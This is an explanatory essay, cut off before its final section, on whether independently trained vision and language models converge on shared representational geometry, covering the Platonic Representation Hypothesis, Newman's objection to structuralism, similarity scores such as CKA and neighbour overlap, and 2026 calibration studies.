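# Do Independently Trained Models Converge on Natural Targets?

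## What problem is agreement between models supposed to solve?

Representational convergence is the growing agreement between separately trained neural networks in how they internally arrange the same items, as the networks become larger or more capable. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers by running the network on examples. Researchers have found that networks often agree on which items are similar and which are not, even when the networks differ in design, training data or modality (the kind of data they receive, such as images, text or sound). The best-known interpretation of this finding comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. This proposal bears on an older problem in the philosophy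 of mind, which is how anything inside a head or a machine comes to be about something outside it.

### Embeddings and their targets

A network encodes each input as a list of numbers called an embedding. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, explain the idea with the words "cat", "kitten" and "truck". Each word's list can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. The arrows for "cat" and "kitten" point in similar directions, and the arrow for "truck" points in a quite different one.

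If an engineer trains the same network twice on the same text, from different random starting values, the vector for "cat" will point in different directions after the two runs, but its relation to the other vectors will be preserved. Ramidi and Scharp conclude that the information in an embedding is relational, so a vector has meaning only alongside many others. The pattern of similarities or distances among a network's embeddings of a set of items is its representational geometry. Researchers can compare this pattern between two networks even when their vectors have different numbers of entries and no entry in one corresponds to any entry in the other.

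In philosophy, a structural representation is an internal structure that is supposed to represent something because relations among its parts mirror relations among the parts of that thing. Maps are the standard example. Artiga points out in *Understanding Structural Representations* that a traveller who uses a map of Europe to get from Paris to Berlin relies on the distances and connections between the dots as well as on the fact that each dot stands for a city. A representation's target is the thing or domain it is about. The target of a printed map is easy to name because the mapmaker had a region in mind and put its name on the sheet. The geometry inside a network has no such label, so anyone who wants to say what it is about must either infer the target from the structure or use something besides structure.

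### Four items in a row

Suppose a network has four internal states, s1 to s4, arranged in a row so that only consecutive states are neighbours. Outside the network, four towns lie along a road in the order Ashby, Barton, Corley, Denham. Matching the states to the towns in order, from s1 with Ashby to s4 with Denham, pairs each state with exactly one town and each town with exactly one state. Two states are neighbours exactly when their towns are. This mapping is an isomorphism, which is a one-to-one mapping between two structures that preserves all the relations under consideration. In symbols, if R is the relation among the states, S the relation among the towns and f the mapping, then R(x, y) holds if and only if S(f(x), f(y)) holds, for every pair of states x and y.

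This requirement rules out most of the 24 ways to pair four states with four towns. For example, if Barton and Corley swap places, the neighbours s1 and s2 are paired with Ashby and Corley, which are not neighbours.

The same row also matches four shades of grey ordered from light to dark, with "one step apart in lightness" as the relation. It also matches a list of four words if, in some body of text, each word appears most often alongside its neighbours on the list. Under the definition, the relations on the two sides don't have to be alike. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, made this point with a random collection of people. If you draw a dot for each person and a line between any two who are acquainted, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although a pencil line is nothing like an acquaintance.

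The row therefore leaves three choices open: the relation, the domain and the item.

The example stipulated which internal states are adjacent, but real states stand in many relations at once. Suppose the four states are arrows at angles of 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, with lengths of 3, 1, 4 and 2. Ordered by direction, they run s1, s2, s3, s4. Ordered by length, they run s2, s4, s1, s3, so s2 now goes with Ashby. Both orders are facts about the same arrows. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, stresses that we can't say whether two structures are isomorphic until we specify which relations the mapping must preserve. The whole numbers and the fractions match if all that matters is how many there are, but not if order matters too, because another fraction lies between any two fractions and no whole number lies between 2 and 3.

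Convergence research has inherited this difficulty. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes agreement about which items are related from agreement about the numerical distances between them, and finds earlier work unclear about which of these converges. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), we can't assess whether the convergence claim is true until we specify what we are comparing and which differences between two networks we will ignore.

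Fixing the relation still leaves the choice of domain open. Towns, greys and words all fit the row, and inspecting the row more closely gives no reason to prefer one of them. This is an isomorphism tie, in which several candidate targets, or several assignments of states to items, fit an internal structure equally well. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a case close to a tie in real systems. Abdou and colleagues had compared how three language models (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) arrange colour words with how a standard three-dimensional coordinate scheme arranges the colours, and they found a modest but statistically significant match. However, the models had learned from text alone. The way people use words such as "turquoise" and "navy" may itself mirror the relations among colours, and then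 a structure that tracks word use will match the colours as a side effect. Williams therefore considers the match insufficient to show that the models represent colours.

Even if the relation is adjacency and the domain is the road, s1 may stand for either Ashby or Denham, because two of the 24 assignments, each the reverse of the other, preserve every adjacency. Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, discusses a mechanical example of the same problem from the philosopher Robert Cummins. A toy car, the Autobot, steers by following a jagged slit in a card. When the card is the right way up, left-hand grooves produce left turns and the car gets through a maze. Inserting the card upside down swaps left and right, so the car no longer gets through, even though the slit is still isomorphic to the path. Johnson distinguishes this case, in which two structures match in more than one way, from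 the case in which one internal structure matches several different external ones. Johnson considers the second case more serious.

That ranking seems right for networks. Ties over which item matches which tend to disappear as a structure becomes less regular. If the gaps between the towns are 10, 20 and 5 kilometres, and the gaps between the states have the same proportions, the reversed assignment no longer preserves distance. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues used such irregularity to match vision and language models "blind", from the two internal geometries with no known pairings. On a set of ten classes, the matching was up to 100 per cent accurate. But the experimenters had chosen the same ten classes on both sides, so the domain was already fixed. Irregular spacing rules out some domains, but four greys with gaps in the proportions 10, 20 and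 5 will still fit as well as the towns do.

### Newman's objection

Newman was criticizing Bertrand Russell's claim in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that people can know only the structure of the external world. On Russell's view, a statement about the unperceived world means only that there is some relation under which the world's parts have a certain structure. People can't know anything more about what that relation is.

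Let W be the row of four. We can pair any four things, say a teaspoon, the Eiffel Tower, the number seven and last Tuesday, with the places in the row, in any order. We can then define a relation that holds between two of the things exactly when their places are adjacent. If we pair them in the order listed, the relation links the teaspoon with the tower, the tower with the number and the number with Tuesday, and nothing else. In the logic Russell used, any such set of pairs is a relation, so any four things have the structure W under some relation. A larger collection includes four things, so part of it has that structure too. We therefore learn from the original statement only that the world has at least four members.

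Newman anticipated the objection that this relation is only a list of pairs. He called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he showed that banning fictitious relations achieves little. In his example, one of four objects is linked to each of the other three, and those three are not linked to each other. If the first object is named a and the others α, β and γ, the links match a real relation, that of having names from different alphabets. This relation is trivial, so Russell's defender has to say that only important relations count. But Newman saw no possible way to test which relations are important when one knows only which things they connect. He concluded that Russell must admit direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as causal proximity, and so give up the doctrine that structure is all anyone knows. Isaac records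 that Russell acknowledged the force of the criticism in a letter to Newman the same year.

Philosophers still disagree about how serious the objection is. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough*, denies that it shows structural claims to be uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman’s Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman’s Objection!*, distinguishes two readings. If a theory says only that some relations exist, it tells us only how many objects there are. If it specifies the structure of the relations among objects without specifying the objects, it tells us a good deal. The two readings give different results for the row of four. The teaspoon and its companions qualify only if the relation is left open. Fixing the relation in each domain excludes them, but the towns, the greys and the words still qualify equally.

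Newman's construction in its crude form does not apply to a comparison between two networks, because the researcher fixes the relation on both sides beforehand, usually as a measure of distance or similarity between embeddings. The researcher therefore cannot define a relation afterward to make the networks match. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* raises a similar objection, warning that on a finite set of items, a sufficiently permissive kind of linear equivalence makes convergence nearly trivial. If two networks each encode four items as four linearly independent vectors, some linear transformation will map one set exactly onto the other, however differently the networks arrange the items. The objection is also more pressing for a comparison between a network and the world, where a theorist may choose the items and the relation after looking at the network.

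For this reason, theorists of structural representation rarely hold that a matching structure is enough for representation. If it were, chance matches would count as representations, and Williams gives two examples. Slight differences in hue among the neurons in someone's brain might happen to mirror a relation among nearby objects (an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea). Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but nobody wants to say that the frog represents the asteroids. Most theorists add that the system must use the correspondence to perform some task. Isaac asks for a reason why the mapping holds, ideally a mechanism that produces it. A photograph has such a mechanism, since straight rays of light carry the layout of the scene onto the film.

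### The argument from convergence

Agreement between models looks like evidence of a reason of this kind. If a single network arranges four greys by lightness, that may be an accident or a quirk of its design. If many networks with little in common all arrive at the same arrangement, accident is much harder to believe, and something must be steering them towards it. The hope is that whatever steers them is also what their representations are about. One can set the argument out in four numbered premises, the last of which carries it from explanation to content:

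1. Separately trained models agree in their representational geometry.
2. The models are independent enough of one another for this agreement to need explaining.
3. A structure in the world explains the agreement better than shared data or shared learning biases do.
4. That structure is the target of the models' representations.

Huh and colleagues picture a real world, Z, of which an image X and a text Y are two projections, much as a camera and a written description might record the same scene. A network trained on images and a network trained on text never receive the same input, but both kinds of input derive from Z. On their account, each network has to capture more of Z as its data and tasks multiply, so the two networks' embeddings align. By a representation of reality, Huh and colleagues mean a representation of the joint probability distribution over the events in the world that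 generate the data. They compare training data to the shadows in Plato's cave and suggest that models are recovering "ever better representations of the actual world outside the cave".

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that the hypothesis can be read modestly, as the claim that models come to share a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations. This reading leaves open the nature of the underlying reality. Huh and colleagues also relate their idea to convergent realism, the view that successful scientific theories gradually reveal what the world is like, and this suggests a stronger reading. On that reading, agreement between models is evidence that they are recovering the structure of reality itself. Landau and Keren dispute this inference.

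Premise 4 also needs its own support, even for someone who grants the other three. It is an inference from what causes a geometry to what the geometry is about, and Landau and Keren note that such inferences face an old difficulty, the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose that dogs regularly cause a certain internal state, and that a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. The state might be about dogs, about dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, or even about the pattern of reflected light that precedes it in either case. A list of causes does not settle which. Landau and Keren argue that comparing tables of similarities cannot settle it either, since the comparison shows that two systems organise their inputs alike but does not show what fixes the content of any one state.

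The rival view is that models agree for more modest reasons. Landau and Keren argue that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures, but that this doesn't show they are converging on reality. Ramidi and Scharp, who are more favourable to the finding itself, hold that a robust correspondence across modalities remains after allowing for trivial effects of data preparation and embedding methods. However, they reject the conclusion that it reveals a fundamental level of reality. The common structure might come from the inductive bias of the embedding algorithms, meaning their tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. It might depend on how human brains process information, since people produced the data. Or it might be local to the environments humans inhabit on Earth.

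Both conclusions can fit every measurement. For example, a network trained on photographs might place four greys in a row, and a network trained on text might place the names of those greys in the same order. A defender of the argument from convergence would say that both networks represent lightness, a feature of the surfaces, and that this explains the shared order. A defender of the rival would say that people with similar eyes and habits took the photographs and wrote the sentences, and that each network learned the order those people left in the data. Comparing more greys and more networks of the same sort would not show which explanation is right, because we would expect the same order under either one.

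## How is agreement measured, and what was first found?

The first premise of the argument from convergence is that separately trained models have similar representational geometries. Testing it requires a score for how closely two geometries match.

### Comparing tables of similarities

Embeddings from different networks can't be compared number by number, so researchers usually compare the relations among items instead. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) measure how similar each pair of items is within each network, then compare the results across networks. With n items, each network yields an n-by-n table, however long its embeddings are. Neuroscientists had already used such tables to compare brain areas and the brains of different species.

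If the entries are inner products (multiply two embeddings number by number and add up the results), rotating or reflecting all of a network's embeddings together doesn't change the table. Kornblith and colleagues reject scores that ignore every difference an invertible linear transformation can remove. Under such a score, networks can match however differently they arrange the items, as with the four linearly independent vectors earlier.

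Their own proposal is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the two whole tables. Let K be the first network's table and L the second's, both centred so that every row and column averages zero. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of items i and j. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables. It is 1 when the tables are identical up to an overall scale, and its minimum is 0.

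To check that CKA detects agreement where it should exist, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting values. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the layer in the same position. CKA identified the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression and less than 16 per cent for several older scores. CKA also rose as the networks' layers became wider, an early sign that agreement might grow with size. Kornblith and colleagues still call measuring similarity between networks "an ill-defined problem", because it isn't clear which aspects of a representation a score should measure.

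### An overlap worked by hand

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses much less of the table. For each item, the researcher lists the k items closest to it in the first network and the k closest in the second, and finds what share of the k neighbours appears on both lists. The score is the average of these shares over all items:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |Sᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / k,

where Sᵢ and Tᵢ are item i's sets of neighbours in the two networks.

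Suppose a vision model receives six photographs and a language model receives their six captions. To keep the arithmetic easy, let each model encode an item as a single number, its position on a line, and let k be 2.

| Item | Position in vision model | Two nearest | Position in language model | Two nearest | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | dog, horse | 0 | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | 1 | cat, horse | 1 | cat, horse | 2 |
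| horse | 3 | dog, cat | 6 | lorry, car | 0 |
| car | 7 | lorry, horse | 9 | lorry, horse | 2 |
| lorry | 8 | car, boat | 8 | car, horse | 1 |
| boat | 12 | lorry, car | 13 | car, lorry | 2 |

The models share 9 of a possible 12 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.75. Some overlap would occur by chance. If a model picked an item's two neighbours at random from the five other items, each pick would have a 2/5 chance of being on the other model's list, so the chance level is 0.4. For k neighbours per item in a collection of n items, the chance level is k/(n − 1), which shrinks as the collection grows.

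CKA for the same six items is about 0.94. It is high because it depends mostly on the broad layout, and both models place the cat at one end and the boat at the other. The overlap is lower because the language model places the horse among the vehicles instead of the animals, which changes all of the horse's neighbours.

Both calculations compare the cat's row in one table with the cat's row in the other, so the researcher must first specify which rows correspond. This is easy for two vision models, because the researcher can give both the same photographs. A vision model and a language model have no input in common, so the researcher needs a collection of images that people have already captioned. If the captions of the cat and the boat are swapped in the example, the overlap drops from 0.75 to 0.33, which is below chance, even though the arrangement of points inside each model has not changed.

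A high score thus shows that a pairing supplied by people preserves neighbours. In the earlier example of four states and four towns, this is like being told that s1 goes with Ashby before the comparison begins. The score does not show whether the pairing could be worked out from the two geometries alone, which experiments on blind matching test.

### Stitching, anchors and shared neurons

Some of the early evidence for shared structure came from joining parts of different networks. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, cut image classifiers in two and attached the front of one to the back of another. Between the halves they placed a stitching layer, a simple mapping trained to convert the first network's embeddings into a form the second could use. The back half came from AlexNet. When intact, AlexNet's first guess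 was wrong for 43 per cent of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Without a trained stitching layer, the hybrids were wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. The early layers were close to interchangeable. With a trained stitching layer after the first layer, the error returned to 43 per cent, even when the front half came from a network trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. The later layers were more specialised. With the cut at the fifth layer, the error was 50 per cent when the front half was trained on ImageNet and 65 per cent when it was trained on places.

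Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used the method to decide between two extreme possibilities. Either every successful network has its own internal representations (the "snowflakes" scenario), or all successful networks end up with roughly the same ones (the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families). They stitched networks trained on human labels to self-supervised networks, which learn most of their structure from unlabelled images. In one such test, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10, stitching added at most 3 per cent to the error, while CKA for the same networks varied between 0.35 and 0.9 from layer to layer.

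Bansal and colleagues think stitching is the better guide here. If someone appended a thousand random numbers to every embedding, CKA would fall, but a stitching layer could discard the useless numbers and lose nothing. However, a successful stitch is harder to interpret because the layer can discard and rearrange information. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that a late layer of one small network could feed an early layer of another with high accuracy, even when the two layers were far apart. They suspect that the stitching layer finds embeddings that differ from those the receiving network normally receives but happen to give similar results. If so, a good stitch shows that one network can use another's information, but not that the two arrange their items alike.

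In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) compared embeddings without training a stitching layer. They chose a set of items as anchors and replaced each embedding with a list of its similarities to the anchors, measured by the angles between the vectors. If two networks preserve the same angles, an item gets the same list in both, even though its original vectors differ. They tested this on two sets of English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, which had been trained on different data. They used about 20,000 words found in both sets, with 300 of these as anchors.

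A direct comparison of the original vectors found no match between the ten-word neighbourhoods in the two sets. After the conversion, the match was 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other, measured as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct words on the two lists. The method also made it possible to attach one network's front half to another's back half with no further training. But it depends on a known correspondence. Words in two English vocabularies can be matched by spelling, while two languages require "parallel anchors", items whose counterparts in the other language are already known.

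Dravid and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, looked for agreement between individual units. They call units in different networks Rosetta neurons if their activity rises and falls together over many images. They searched eight vision models, including classifiers and image generators, and kept only pairs of units that were among each other's five best matches. They typically found about 50 shared concepts, including contours, colours and parts of objects. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) extended the search to language models, with examples from models of about 350 million to 14 billion parameters (a network's adjustable numbers).

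Dravid and colleagues suggest that certain visual concepts are "inherently embedded in the natural world". Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the units match. Six of the eight models learned from ImageNet, so the concepts might be embedded in ImageNet instead. For ImageNet's images of the tench, a fish, the shared units included ones for a person's head, hand and shirt, presumably because many of the photos show people holding their catch. The search also keeps only the best matches, so it can show that some units are shared but not how much of each network they make up.

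### The experiments of 2024

Huh and colleagues brought these findings together and added two larger comparisons of their own. They hypothesize that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in training objective, data and modality. They describe this as the Anna Karenina scenario, in which successful networks agree on a representation, with the added claim that this representation reflects the reality behind the data. An overlap score can test whether networks agree, but for the claim about reality they rely on a theoretical model of learning and a small study of colour.

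Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Seventeen were vision transformers, a widely used design, ranging in size from "tiny" to "giant" and trained in several ways. Sixty were smaller networks of an older design, each trained to place related images close together, and one was an untrained network with random settings. To measure competence, they tested every model on the 19 classification tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, which checks how well a model's embeddings transfer to new kinds of image. They counted a task as solved if a model reached at least 80 per cent of the best performance among the 78. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and computed the overlap within each group, using k = 10 and 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of scenes.

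Models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. Huh and colleagues adapt Tolstoy again, writing that "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way." But the strong and weak models may also differ in their training data. Fifty-six of the 78 models had learned from specially assembled image sets, many of them synthetic. A network trained only on synthetic textures might do badly on the benchmark and also disagree with other models just because its training images were odd. This comparison therefore can't fully separate the effect of capability from the effect of training on ordinary photographs.

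The second comparison, between vision models and language models, was more surprising. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with their captions from Wikipedia, gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models, and again computed the overlap with k = 10. The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, in several sizes. Because no one knows in advance which layers of the two models should correspond, the researchers scored every pairing of layers and kept the highest score. Turning each caption into one embedding by averaging over all its tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes) gave a clear signal, but using only the last token did not.

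The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of captions matched the vision models' arrangement of images. The relation was roughly linear, and better vision models also matched the language models more closely. The highest scores went to CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with their captions. Because CLIP had already learned from language, its scores are poor evidence of independent convergence, but they show that the measure responds to a known link. After further training to classify ImageNet pictures, CLIP agreed less with the language models.

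Huh and colleagues reasoned that if alignment reflects a more accurate picture of reality, more aligned models should perform better on other tasks. They found that language models' scores on a test of common-sense reasoning rose roughly linearly with their alignment with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions. On a test of school mathematics, scores stayed low until alignment was fairly high and then climbed. But stronger language models tend to do better on everything, so these correlations don't establish that alignment contributes to the reasoning.

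### What a score of 0.16 means

Cross-modal overlap rose with capability, but only to about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. An image and its caption thus shared, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours. The chance level for a single comparison of layers is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so the best models scored about sixteen times higher than chance. However, the reported figure is the highest of many scores, and taking the highest also raises the score expected by chance, so 0.01 is a lenient baseline.

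One possible reason for the gap is that a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture. A photograph of a dog on a beach might have the caption "Rex in 2009", and no language model could recover the beach from that. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that two models can't arrive at the same representation if they have access to fundamentally different information. They expect the information the two inputs share to set an upper limit on agreement.

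Huh and colleagues made a preliminary test of this idea with a set of images that have long, detailed descriptions. They used a language model, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, to condense each description to several lengths, and computed the overlap for each length. The longer captions aligned better with the images. This supports the view that missing information accounts for part of the gap, though a longer caption brings the text closer both to the scene and to what a human describer noticed in it.

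The result also depends on the choice of score. Huh and colleagues began with CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same modality. They defend switching to nearest neighbours by arguing that it may not matter whether models agree on exactly how dissimilar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They also tried a version of CKA restricted to each item's k nearest neighbours, and the trend became clearer as they reduced k. Their defence is reasonable, but it narrows the finding to cross-modal evidence that is mainly about models increasingly agreeing on which items are close together. It is much less clear that models agree on how all the items are arranged.

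Huh and colleagues leave open whether a score of 0.16 indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. Later researchers studied this question with larger samples and with calibration, which compares a score with those obtained after shuffling the pairs.

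## How much of the agreement survives stricter tests?

In 2026, four groups of researchers re-examined the evidence that vision models and language models converge. All four used the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions from Huh and colleagues' experiments, along with many of the same models, but they reached different conclusions about which parts of the representational geometry the models share. The later groups replied to the earlier ones.

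### Scores that rise without any agreement

CKA can be high for two networks that have nothing in common. If each network assigned every item a random vector with thousands of dimensions, the vectors would be nearly at right angles to one another. Each network's similarity table would then have large entries on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and small entries everywhere else. The two tables would look alike, so CKA would be high.

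In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that this inflation grows roughly with d/n, where d is the network's width (the number of entries in an embedding) and n is the number of items. When they simulated independent random embeddings, CKA approached 0.8 for the widest ones, while neighbour overlap stayed below 0.1. The chance level for neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

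Larger models usually have wider embeddings, so raw CKA can rise with model size even if the larger models have no more in common than the smaller ones. Gröger and colleagues compared 12 language models with 17 vision models (204 pairs), and the embedding widths ranged from about a fifth of the number of items to eight times that number.

Depth causes a related problem, because researchers usually report the highest score over all pairings of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairings, while models with 24 and 32 layers have 768. The highest of 768 chance scores will tend to exceed the highest of 144, so deeper models have an advantage simply because there are more pairings to search.

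Calibration corrects for both effects. The researcher leaves each model's embeddings as they are, shuffles which caption goes with which image, and computes the score again. After a few hundred shuffles, the researcher takes a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is then

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)),

where s is the score for the true pairing. A perfect score stays at 1, and any score at or below the threshold becomes 0. Suppose that CKA is 0.60 and shuffled pairs reach a threshold of 0.50. The calibrated score is only 0.20. If neighbour overlap is 0.16 and its threshold is 0.02, the calibrated score is about 0.14, so calibration changes little. When the reported score is the highest over all layers, Gröger and colleagues apply each shuffle to every layer of one model and take the highest score again, so that the threshold includes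 the benefit of searching.

Gröger and colleagues then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for a score based on Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of embeddings remain after the best rotation. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They describe the trend in the global scores as having largely disappeared, although a correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero.

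Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models share distances as well as neighbours. A version of CKA that responds mainly to items lying close together showed no alignment after calibration. The models thus increasingly matched in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Aristotle's account of relatives in the *Categories*, which claims that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They present it as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, since two models that match in their whole geometry must also match in their neighbourhoods, but not the reverse. In a test with video models, neighbour overlap again rose with language-model capability, but only when the video model was large enough.

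Gröger and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their calibration. Similarity between representations has no true scale to check against, so they report whether they find evidence of convergence without claiming to prove it either way. Shuffling also assumes that every item could equally well have been paired with any other, and a collection with natural clusters would need restricted shuffles. This second limit affects how to interpret the neighbour result, because an unrestricted shuffle pairs pictures of animals with captions about vehicles. Two models that agreed only on such broad categories would still score well above the threshold.

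### Closer neighbours in larger collections

In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are about 1 per cent of the collection and may not be very similar to the item. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a photograph of a car. If the collection has only a few cars, both models will pick those cars because nothing closer is available. In a much larger collection, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same model of car seen from another side. The choices then differ, though both are reasonable.

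To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 items as starting points but enlarged the collection they searched for neighbours. They used one million image-caption pairs from Wikipedia and then 15 million from LAION, a dataset gathered from the web, after removing near-duplicates. At a million items, the neighbours were indeed closer. The average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in the vision model DINOv2, and between a caption and its nearest neighbour from 0.50 to 0.76 in the language model OpenLLaMA.

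Neighbour overlap between the two models fell sharply as the collection grew. With k = 10, it dropped from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 among 15 million items, and with k = 1, from 0.058 to 0.001. However, when Koepke and colleagues set k to 1 per cent of the collection at each size, the overlap remained stable.

A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, which is below one in a million for ten neighbours among 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues reply that two identical representations would agree at every scale, so beating chance by a large factor doesn't amount to convergence. Their controls support this by showing that two models can share fine neighbourhoods. Pairs of models with the same modality, such as two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. But the two sizes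 of OpenLLaMA are hardly independent, so these figures show what is possible more than what to expect from separately developed models.

This result changes how we should interpret the neighbour agreement that survived calibration. Gröger and colleagues called it local, but they measured it with ten neighbours among 1,024 items. Koepke and colleagues argue that a neighbourhood of this size reflects broad categories, and that the "local" agreement that survived and the "global" agreement that vanished both reflect the same coarse overlap.

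The link between capability and agreement also depends on k, the number of nearest neighbours compared for each item. In a collection of a million items, stronger language models matched DINOv2 hardly any better than weaker ones when k was 10, but they did match it better when k was 1 per cent of the collection.

Koepke and colleagues then went back to the original 1,024 items to see whether the trend continued in newer language models. They tested 55 models and looked at those that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest model in the 2024 study, on at least one benchmark. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did, so alignment seemed to level off. The old trend partly continued on two measures closer to the models' training task, the commonsense test HellaSwag and the prediction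 of Wikipedia text. The newer models' alignment levelled off with all four sizes of the vision model DINOv2, but they were not paired with newer vision models, so limits in the vision models could explain some of the levelling off.

Short captions are another possible reason for low agreement. Huh and colleagues had found that longer captions align better with images, and Koepke and colleagues followed this up with machine-written captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet images. Their ceiling was the agreement between two vision models given the same images. Longer captions narrowed the gap between vision and language, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, CKA between the modalities was 83 to 92 per cent of the ceiling. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings, reached only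 51 to 58 per cent.

To locate the disagreement between modalities, Koepke and colleagues kept only the main directions along which the embeddings vary. RSA was highest, at 0.75, when they kept three directions, and fell to 0.55 as they restored the others. Models of the same modality ordered the items consistently along the discarded directions, so those directions were not noise. This account fits less well with their result for images of the same class. When they applied RSA only to those images, agreement between modalities reached 77 to 85 per cent of the ceiling, a larger share than for the ordering of all the images. The two modalities must therefore share some structure within categories too.

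Koepke and colleagues also tested what happens when images and captions don't come in unique pairs, since in real data one image can have many good captions and one caption can suit many images. They took a dataset with 11 generated captions for each image, and another with 12 generated images for each text, and added the extra items to one side only. Neighbour overlap fell, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. Once a text has 12 images, each image's nearest neighbours are mostly other images for that text, while the text's nearest neighbour must be a text paired with a different set of images. A version of the score that adapts the number of neighbours to the local density of items stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the drop as a limitation of the measure, and it shouldn't count as evidence that the models disagree.

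### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* disputes a different part of the Aristotelian hypothesis. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. Gröger and colleagues found that the trend in neighbour overlap survived calibration and the trend in CKA mostly did not, but either difference between the scores could explain this result. The new study therefore tested links and distances separately, at both local and global scales.

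They used minimum spanning trees for global links. A minimum spanning tree connects all the items with the smallest possible total length, and for n items it has n − 1 links. In the earlier example of six photographs and captions, each model places the items on a line, so its tree joins every item to the next one along. The vision model's tree has the links cat–dog, dog–horse, horse–car, car–lorry and lorry–boat. The language model's has cat–dog, dog–horse, horse–lorry, lorry–car and car–boat. They share three of five links, so the tree overlap is 0.6. The tree counts as global because it connects every item, whereas neighbour lists can leave distant clusters unconnected.

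Tree overlap and neighbour overlap were both significantly above chance after calibration for each of the same 204 pairs of models, and both generally rose with model size. The correlation between the two scores across pairs was 0.968. The researchers concluded that agreement about which items are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

They then kept the same links and gave each shared link a weight according to how well the models agreed on its length. If the link has length a in one model and b in the other, after adjusting for each model's overall scale, its weight is

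w = exp(−|ln a − ln b| / τ).

Here τ sets the tolerance and is unrelated to the calibration threshold. If a link's lengths differ by 10 per cent, its weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01.

As the researchers tightened the tolerance through these three values, the calibrated neighbour score kept 85.6, 39.2 and 5.8 per cent of its unweighted value. The tree score kept 83.0, 34.9 and 5.5 per cent. Some loss is inevitable, because a stricter tolerance lowers the weight of every imperfect match. The rise with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. The local and global scores diverged only under very strict tolerances. At the strictest (τ = 0.0001), 89.7 per cent of pairs still had significant local agreement, compared with 40.2 per cent for the tree score.

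The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and language models. It also appeared when the researchers replaced ordinary distances with distances adjusted for the local shape of the data. On this account, the contrast between links and distances matters much more than scale. The researchers note that a spanning tree captures only one kind of global structure.

### Ordering the tests by strength

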